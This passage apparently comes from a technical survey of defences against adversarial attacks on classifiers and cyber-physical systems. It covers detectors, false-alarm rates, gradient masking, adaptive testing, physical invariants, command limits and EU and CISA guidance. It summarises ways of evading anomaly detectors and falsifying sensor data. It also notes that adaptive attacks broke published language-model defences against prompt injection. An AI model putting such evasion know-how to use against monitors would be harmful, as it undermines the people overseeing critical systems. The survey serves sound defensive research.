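A defender can put a separate detector in front of the classifier to reject altered inputs, instead of making the classifier more robust. *Soteria* (Alasmary, Abusnaina and colleagues, 2020) does this for the attack that hides malware for connected devices by adding a harmless program to it. It numbers the blocks in a program's control-flow graph in two ways, by how many links they have and by their distance from the start. It then takes ten random walks through each numbered version of the graph and counts short sequences of block numbers. Adding a second program changes the numbering throughout the graph, so these sequences change too.

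An autoencoder trained only on unaltered programs reconstructs the counts. Soteria rejects the program if the reconstruction error is too large on at least half of the walks. Otherwise, a classifier labels the program as harmless or as one of three malware families.

Soteria detected 97.79% of 30,078 adversarial examples. It also rejected 206 unaltered programs (6.16%), all of them malware from a single family. It rejected none of the 600 harmless programs, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.5%.

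The average detection rate overstates the protection because an attacker can choose which harmless program to add. When Alasmary and colleagues combined malware with the largest harmless program, which had 443 blocks, detection fell to 85.34%. Of these 2,742 examples, 287 passed the detector and were then labelled harmless by the classifier, so about one in ten got through both stages. The method also depends on recovering the control-flow graph, and malware authors can prevent this by obscuring their code.

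A detector of this kind gives attackers another target. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) alters a text so that the detector reports tampering while the classifier still labels the text correctly. Moderators who see enough of these alarms may stop trusting the detector, which could help a later attack.

### When attacks are rare

The city's anomaly detector in the earlier example raised about 110 false alarms for each attack it caught, and the ratio gets worse as attacks become rarer. If only one input in 100,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal inputs will average 0.95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones per 100,000 inputs. That is about 1,050 false alarms for each true one, and catching every attack would only reduce the ratio to about 1,000 to one. To raise as many true alarms as false ones, the detector would need a false-alarm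 rate of about 0.001%, a thousand times lower.

Few published defences come near that rate. The adversarially trained detector for connected devices in *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* wrongly flagged about 2% of normal traffic, or some 21,600 of 1.08 million samples. Its overall accuracy of 95.3% is a poor measure of false alarms, because most of the test data consisted of attacks.

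Adding a second detector does not solve the problem either. If an alarm from either detector counts, their false alarms add up. If both have to agree, and each has the rates above with independent errors, there are only about 11 false alarms for each true one, but an attacker then has to evade only one detector.

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That rate means between one and two false alarms a day for a detector that makes one judgement a minute, and 86 for one that makes a judgement every second. On a simulated chemical plant, the classical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances at moderate severity. On data from a real sodium-cooling facility, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural networks did worst. The two processes are different, so some of the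 gap may be due to the equipment rather than the simulation, but it is still a strong reason to set thresholds and measure detection on the operator's own data.

Adversarial training can make a detector miss attacks or raise too many false alarms. In *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* (2026), a random forest recovered its accuracy after training on generated attack traffic but then failed to flag attacks in real-time tests. Another model raised too many false alarms. A transformer gave the best balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms.

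### Defences that hid the gradient

Defensive distillation was one of the best-known early defences for neural networks. The developer trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training, the software divides both networks' scores by a large number, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. It skips this division when the second network is in use. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported in 2015 that the defence cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%.

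Suppose the scores for two classes differ by 60 and the temperature is 20. Training divides the difference by the temperature, giving 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 95%. In use, the difference stays at 60, and the probability is so close to 100% that a computer rounds it to exactly 100%. Small changes to the input then have no measurable effect on the probability, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient cannot start.

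Distillation, however, leaves the decision boundary close to the inputs. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2016 that an attacker could take the gradient of the scores before their conversion to probabilities, and their attacks succeeded on distilled networks every time. Other defences failed for similar reasons. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient. They broke six of these completely and one partly. They replaced steps that had no useful gradient with smooth approximations when calculating the attack, and averaged the gradient over many random draws when a defence added randomness.

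An attacker may not need a gradient. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* lists an experiment against a rule-based detector for an industrial control system. A program learned by trial and error to falsify a series of sensor readings, and after 600 rounds the detection rate had fallen from 100% to 0%.

Chen and colleagues reported a similar result for power grids in 2025. When the attacker knew the defended network, distillation, gradient masking and two forms of adversarial training each detected 0% of the attacks in all three grids tested. The same networks were 90% to 99% accurate on ordinary data.

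The 0% score is a harsh measure because the attacker's search had no limit on the size of the perturbation. The attacker could always succeed by cancelling the false data, which would leave normal readings and no attack. A defence that forced the attacker to give up most of the false data would therefore also score 0%. On their original network, Chen and colleagues measured the proportion of the false data that remained after the perturbation, which fell as the attacker tried to hide larger errors. The same measurement for each defence would show whether any of them had reduced the harm.

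Newer kinds of classifier have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences for language models, including some against prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

### What a sound test requires

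These failures have led to stricter expectations for an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. For the systems in a city, a sound test would meet these conditions:

- The attacker knows the whole defence, including its thresholds, and tries to evade the classifier, any separate detector and any physical check together. Only keys and fresh random numbers stay secret.
- The attack suits the defence, for example by averaging over its randomness.
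- The testers try several attacks, including some that need no gradient, and count an input as evaded if any of them succeeds.
- They raise the limit on the perturbation until nearly every attack succeeds. If success stays low even with a very large limit, the search has probably failed.
- The altered input stays within the feasible set and still serves the attacker's purpose.
- The testers report false alarms at the same threshold, on data with a realistic share of attacks.

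None of the ensemble, cleaning, risk-profiling or detection results above meets these conditions. Chen and colleagues' attacker knew the original network and the old grid equations, but not the ten networks in use. Someone who obtained all ten could search for readings that fool most of them, so the defence depends on replacing the networks before an attacker can do this. The spelling checker failed against TextFooler, which was not designed to evade it. The attacks on the insulin system were designed to fool only the network that predicts glucose, not the anomaly detector. Alasmary and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew Soteria's design, but all their adversarial examples came from an older method not designed to evade it. An attacker could run Soteria's random walks many times and choose additions that usually pass.

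Adversarial training has the best record of the defences that lack a proof of robustness. Madry and colleagues' version withstood the 2018 re-examination, though its protection was partial and applied only to small changes to images. The tests on tweets and botnets are weaker evidence because Dyrmishi and colleagues, although they attacked the retrained models directly, used standard attacks with fixed settings. The perfect scores on botnet traffic in particular need a test with larger perturbations, because an attack whose search gets stuck can fail every time even if the model is vulnerable.

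Randomised smoothing needs no adaptive testing within its certified radius, because the proof covers every possible attack there. It offers no guarantee outside that radius, and a false meter reading or an added word can easily fall outside it.

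## Defences that use the rest of the system

A float switch that cuts the power to a pump when a tank is full works whether or not the city's anomaly detector has raised an alarm. Safeguards like this limit the damage when a classifier is wrong, though they do not make it harder to evade. Many also protect against broken sensors and faulty software, which is useful because operators often cannot tell an attack from a fault in real time (Abshari and Sridhar, 2025, *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*).

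### Measurements that are hard to falsify

A sensor can authenticate its measurements by using a secret key to calculate a short code from each reading and a running counter. The control centre has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects any reading whose code does not match. Someone who alters readings in transit cannot produce a valid code, and a replayed recording fails because its counter is out of date. But old sensors often cannot calculate codes, so a gateway may have to do it for them. An attacker who takes over the gateway can authenticate false readings. Authentication also does not protect against tampering with the sensor itself or its surroundings.

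A grid operator can block stealthy false data without authenticating every meter. Such data match the readings that a real change in the grid's state would produce. If the authenticated meters alone determine the whole state, any such change would alter at least one of their readings, which the attacker cannot falsify. For a state with *n* unknowns, the operator needs to authenticate at least *n* well-chosen meters, which is two in the three-meter example and 299 of the 1,122 in the 300-bus test grid. With fewer, an attacker who controls enough of the other meters can always inject some stealthy false data.

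Redundant sensors measure the same quantity more than once. With three level sensors in a tank, the controller can use the middle reading. If the true level is about 60 cm and an attacker makes one sensor report 90 cm, the middle reading is still about 60 cm. An attacker who controls two of the three sensors can set the middle reading to any value. In general, the middle of 2*k* + 1 readings stays accurate when up to *k* of them are false. This only helps if the attacker has to compromise the sensors separately, so three sensors that report through one gateway give little more protection than one.

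Sensors of different types are harder to falsify together. In 2025, nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance advises operators to train staff to check a model's output in other ways, such as with vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

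A physical invariant is a relationship that always holds while the equipment works properly. Suppose a tank has a floor area of 50 square metres, and 100 cubic metres of water flow in each hour while 60 flow out. The level must rise by 0.8 metres an hour. If an attacker freezes the level reading to hide an overflow, the reading will be 5 cm too low within four minutes, and a check that tolerates errors of up to 5 cm will raise an alarm. Unlike a trained detector, the check does not depend on which situations appeared in the training data.

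An attacker who also controls the outflow meter can report an outflow of 100, so that the two readings agree again. The meters further down the pipe then have to show the extra 40 cubic metres, so the attacker has to control them too. Each invariant that shares a sensor with another adds to the sensors the attacker must control, until the chain of invariants reaches a quantity that nobody measures, such as leakage.

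The attacker can also stay within the tolerance. If the check starts afresh every hour, a false drift of 4 cm an hour always passes and adds up to almost a metre in a day. Running the calculation over a whole day would reveal the drift, but ordinary meter errors also add up over that time. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers must understand the process thoroughly to write invariants, and that the resulting detectors usually stay fixed while threats change.

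### Limits on commands and a safe fallback

Unlike invariants, limits on commands can stop an attacker who makes the equipment do something dangerous and lets the sensors report it correctly. Suppose the last authenticated reading put the water 1 metre below the rim of the same tank. In the worst case, with the outflow closed, the level rises by 2 metres an hour, so a limiter could let the pump run for at most 30 minutes before another authenticated reading is required. The limiter applies regardless of who sent the command or why, so it also protects against a mistaken operator or a software assistant that has followed a stranger's instructions.

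Controller settings need limits too. Hu and colleagues describe an attack on a simulated chemical plant that changed the sign of one controller setting, which made the controller heat the reactor when it should have cooled it. The pressure rose until it set off the high-pressure alarm. A rule requiring this setting to stay negative would have blocked the change.

An attacker can still do harm within the limits, for instance by wasting water or wearing out a pump by switching it on and off frequently. A limit is also useless if it relies on a reading that the attacker has falsified, so the most important limits need their own sensor, separate from the network, like the float switch.

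When a check fails, the system needs a safe way to carry on. CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which control returns from the model to conventional automation or to people, and to include this in their existing safety procedures. It also warns that staff who rely on a model can lose the skill to run the equipment by hand, which would make manual fallback unsafe.

An attacker may want to trigger the fallback. The simulated plant shuts down automatically when, for example, the reactor pressure exceeds 3,000 kilopascals. Of the 113 attacks in the test set that Hu and colleagues generated, 103 ended in a shutdown, which they counted as a success. Of 100 test attacks on a real robot arm, 35 set off a built-in alarm that stopped the arm immediately. Stopping protects people and equipment but halts production. For a water supply or a power grid, it is usually better to fall back in stages,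 for example by keeping the last verified settings and slowing the process before stopping it.

### Accounts, alerts and reports

On a social platform, anything that slows an attacker also affects honest users, because both use the same tools. The table is inferred from how the attacks in earlier sections work, not from trials on a live platform.

| Safeguard | What it hinders | What an attacker can still do | Burden on honest users |
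|---|---|---|---|
| A cost for each account, such as a fee, a phone number or an identity check | Large groups of Sybil accounts or virtual cars | Buy or hijack existing accounts | Shuts out people without money or documents, and makes anonymity harder |
| Limits on how often an account can post | Test messages and mass posting | Spread the work over many accounts | Blocks reporters and volunteers who post a lot in an emergency |
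| Digital signatures on official alerts | Forged notices from a utility or the police | Spread rumours that claim no official source, or steal the signing key | Small organisations have to manage keys, and screenshots lose the signature |
| A delay before a report takes effect | Short-lived false reports that other people soon contradict | Keep up the false report for longer than the delay | Warnings of real accidents and leaks arrive later |

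Account costs and rate limits depend on each other. The attack by Lowd and Meek needed about 25,000 queries against one of their spam filters. At 50 messages a day, that would take one account 500 days, but 500 accounts could do it in one day. If each account cost $5, the attacker would pay $2,500, while an honest user would pay $5. This might deter a spammer but not someone trying to black out a city.

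A signature proves who sent an alert but doesn't prove that the alert is true, and it protects people only if they have learned to distrust unsigned ones. Most people in the traffic study said they would probably act on a text from an unknown sender. Signed alerts may be more useful for correcting a false message quickly, because recipients can check that the correction is genuine.

A delay works only if someone can contradict the report. A false jam on a secluded road, like the one researchers created on Waze, could outlast the delay. Platforms could make a delay less burdensome by immediately showing a report as unconfirmed and rerouting traffic only after other evidence supports it.

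### Correcting a false message while running the grid

*Protecting infrastructure performance from disinformation attacks* (Jamalzadeh, Barker and colleagues, 2022) combines a model of how a false message spreads with a model of a power network, and is one of the few studies to cover both layers. The message offers cheap electricity, and the defender can respond by changing the flow of power and by sending correct information to selected districts.

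The first part borrows a standard model of epidemics. In each district, *S* is the share of people who have not yet seen the message, *I* the share who believe it and use more power, and *R* the share who have rejected it. These shares change at the rates

d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*,

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − γ*I*,

d*R*/d*t* = γ*I*,

where β measures how readily the message wins people over and γ how quickly believers see through it. Suppose 1% of a district believes the message and the other 99% has not seen it. With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, the share of believers grows to about 1.2% in one period. With γ = 0.5, it shrinks to about 0.9%. The message therefore spreads widely only if β is larger than γ.

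The second part is an optimisation that minimises total unmet demand across all places and periods. For each period, it chooses how much power to send along each line and which districts receive a correction, up to a maximum number of districts. A correction reduces the growth in believers in that district by a fixed proportion.

The case study covers Los Angeles County, with more than 500 buses and 600 lines. The real layout is secret, so the researchers used a synthetic grid and assigned each census area of about 1,600 residents to the nearest bus. They assumed that social media could reach 82% of people, that 92% of electricity use could respond to a price, and that the message had initially reached 1% of people. Line capacities allowed flows to vary by 20% from normal. The range of values for β and γ came from the survey by Raman and colleagues on the fake London discount.

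Shortages grew as β rose and shrank as γ rose, and β had the larger effect. When γ was at least as large as β, the number of districts needing corrections was no more than 20% of the baseline figure. That number depended more on how long the message kept spreading than on how high demand peaked. This suggests that a power company should prepare for a long campaign of corrections, and that teaching people beforehand to recognise false offers could reduce the need for one.

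Jamalzadeh and colleagues do not report how much of the shortage the corrections prevented, so the results are a plan for using corrections rather than evidence that they work. There is also a problem with the demand formula. As printed, it simplifies to

demand = normal demand × (1 + *r*ρ*I*),

where *r* is 0.92 and ρ is given as −0.7. Believing in a discount would then reduce demand. The figure of −0.7 is a price elasticity, which has to be multiplied by the change in price, so a 50% discount would raise demand by 35%. Because the reported shortages grow with the number of believers, the software probably used a positive value, but it is unclear which one.

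The model simplifies both layers. Messages never pass between districts, and a correction does not slow later spread by reducing the number of believers who pass the message on, so the model may understate what corrections can do. But the optimiser can set the flow on each line separately, while flows in a real grid depend on the voltage angles, which may make shortages harder to avoid. The plan also assumes that the power company knows a false message is circulating and how fast it spreads. The company would have to learn this from the platform, its customers or a sudden rise in demand.

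### A second channel before a machine moves

Requiring confirmation through a channel the sender does not control can also stop a false message from making a machine act. An operator who receives an urgent request by email could confirm it by calling a number already on file. A home assistant could ask for approval on the user's phone before opening a window, as Google's does for sensitive actions.

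A second channel helps most when the two channels fail independently. If an attacker has a 10% chance of forging a message in one channel and an independent 5% chance in the other, the chance of forging both is 0.5%. If both messages arrive on the same hijacked phone, the second adds almost no protection. The approval screen should also show the action itself, such as "open bedroom window", instead of text supplied by the message. Even then, Hatami and colleagues' warning about faked audio and video applies to any channel that relies on a person recognising a voice or face.

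Physical sensors can be the second channel for checking reports from the public. If 50 people report a burst pipe but the pressure has not changed, the water company can send a crew to look before it closes a valve. However, a false message can produce its own confirmation. A rumour that the water is about to run out makes people fill their bathtubs, and the pressure drops. The company therefore needs to check something that the rumour cannot cause. A burst pipe makes the flow into a district exceed the total on customers' meters, while filling bathtubs raises both. This is an inference from how the social and physical layers interact, and the check requires customer meters that report quickly.

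Confirmation by a person takes time, so it suits slow actions such as closing a valve or changing a price. A relay that has to act within milliseconds must rely on fixed limits instead. CISA recommends limiting active control by AI when no person is involved, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Too many requests also tire people, and someone who approves 30 harmless actions a day may approve the next one without reading it.

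### Defenders trained against simulated attackers

Ordinary adversarial training alters individual inputs. Two studies from 2025 instead trained defenders against a program that attacks the whole system, partly because recorded attacks are scarce.

Evo-Defender, built by Hu and colleagues, has an attack generator and a detector that improve in turns. The generator changes sensor readings, actuator commands and controller settings. It uses a neural network to predict the effect of each candidate attack, favours those that push the equipment towards its safety limits and differ from earlier attacks, and then runs the chosen one. If the detector makes a mistake, the system saves the data and retrains the detector on them, along with a few representative older examples to preserve the effects of earlier training.

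The researchers generated 336 attacks on the simulated chemical plant and 300 on the robot arm, which stacks six plastic blocks into a pyramid. The table shows the results for successful attacks that were not in the training data. The three comparison detectors predict the next readings and raise an alarm when the actual readings differ too much from the predictions.

| Equipment | Detector | Attacks detected | Runs with a false alarm |
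|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chemical plant | Evo-Defender | 89 of 103 | 7 of 103 |
| Simulated chemical plant | Three comparison detectors | 103 of 103 each | 36 to 38 of 103 |
| Real robot arm | Evo-Defender | 38 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Real robot arm | Three comparison detectors | 5 to 14 of 44 | 0 of 44 |

On the chemical plant, Evo-Defender detected somewhat fewer attacks than the other methods but raised far fewer false alarms. Each run had at least five hours of operation before the attack. If all the false alarms came in those hours, Evo-Defender raised one about every three days and the others one about every 14 hours. On the robot arm, Evo-Defender was clearly better at detection. The comparison favours it, though, because it had trained on attacks from the same generator that produced the test attacks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the generated attacks may not cover everything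 an intelligent attacker would try.

*Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Alqithami, 2025) describes programs that learn to defend a simulated factory with eight subsystems and 64 sensors. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A local defender watches each subsystem and can raise an alert, isolate the subsystem or install a software patch. A coordinator receives summaries from all eight and can divide the network or restart machines. An attacking program learns to scan the network, spread through it, overload it and falsify data. The defenders, coordinator and attacker trained together for 1,000 rounds.

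The published results do not support Alqithami's conclusion that the hierarchy substantially improves on earlier methods. Averaged over three training runs, the hierarchical system and a version without a coordinator each caught about 70% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. With 24 defenders, the hierarchy took about seven times as long to train. Both systems did much better than a set of fixed rules, but those rules were no better than random guessing, catching 48% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 50%. The learned systems also took about five times as long as the rules to detect an attack. None of the published comparisons removes the learning attacker from training, so they do not show how much it contributed.

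A false-alarm rate of 6.7% would be a serious problem in a real factory. A defender that made one judgement a minute would raise about 96 false alarms a day, and each could lead it to isolate working equipment. An attacker might then stop production just by making normal traffic look suspicious.

Neither study tested its finished defender against a new attacker trained to beat it, so neither shows how easily an attacker could evade its defender. There is reason to think evasion is possible. On the chemical plant, Evo-Defender reports an attack only after at least 100 consecutive stretches of data look abnormal. An attacker who could make one stretch in every hundred look normal would never set off the alarm. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work by Erba and Tippenhauer, who evaded three published anomaly detectors by falsifying sensor readings, without inside knowledge of the models.

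Alqithami offers a proof that no attacker can keep every subsystem compromised for ever if the defenders' penalty *c* for each one is larger than the attacker's reward *r*. The proof starts from

*r*ϱ*N* − *c*ϱ*N* ≤ 0,

where *N* is the number of subsystems and ϱ is the share that the attacker holds, and concludes that ϱ is at most *r*/*c*. But ϱ appears in both terms and cancels out, so the inequality puts no limit on it. Until someone tests these defenders against adaptive attacks, operators should treat them as an extra source of alarms and keep the physical limits in place.

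### What is binding and what is advice

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a summary that is not legally binding. Developers must take measures suited to the system's risks and circumstances against poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality. The system's instructions must state how accurate it is and how the developer measured this.

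The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A model that helps keep water pressure safe could therefore fall under Article 15, but a social platform's spam filter is not on the list. The duty does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

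Article 15 does not specify how often a system must resist attacks or how large a perturbation it must withstand. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and aim to inform the technical standards and benchmarks that will make them more specific. Without those specifics, a developer could test only against a weak attack and still claim an appropriate level of robustness.

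The principles published by CISA and its partners on 3 December 2025 are voluntary advice. They are more specific than Article 15 about the system around a model. For example, large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. Under the principles, operators should first test a model away from live equipment and compare the number of false alarms they expect with the number of real events. Where possible, data should flow out of the control network to the model, without giving the model a permanent connection back in.

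An operator can use contracts to make some of this advice binding on its suppliers. The agencies recommend requiring suppliers to disclose which AI features a product contains, report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and let the operator switch those features off.
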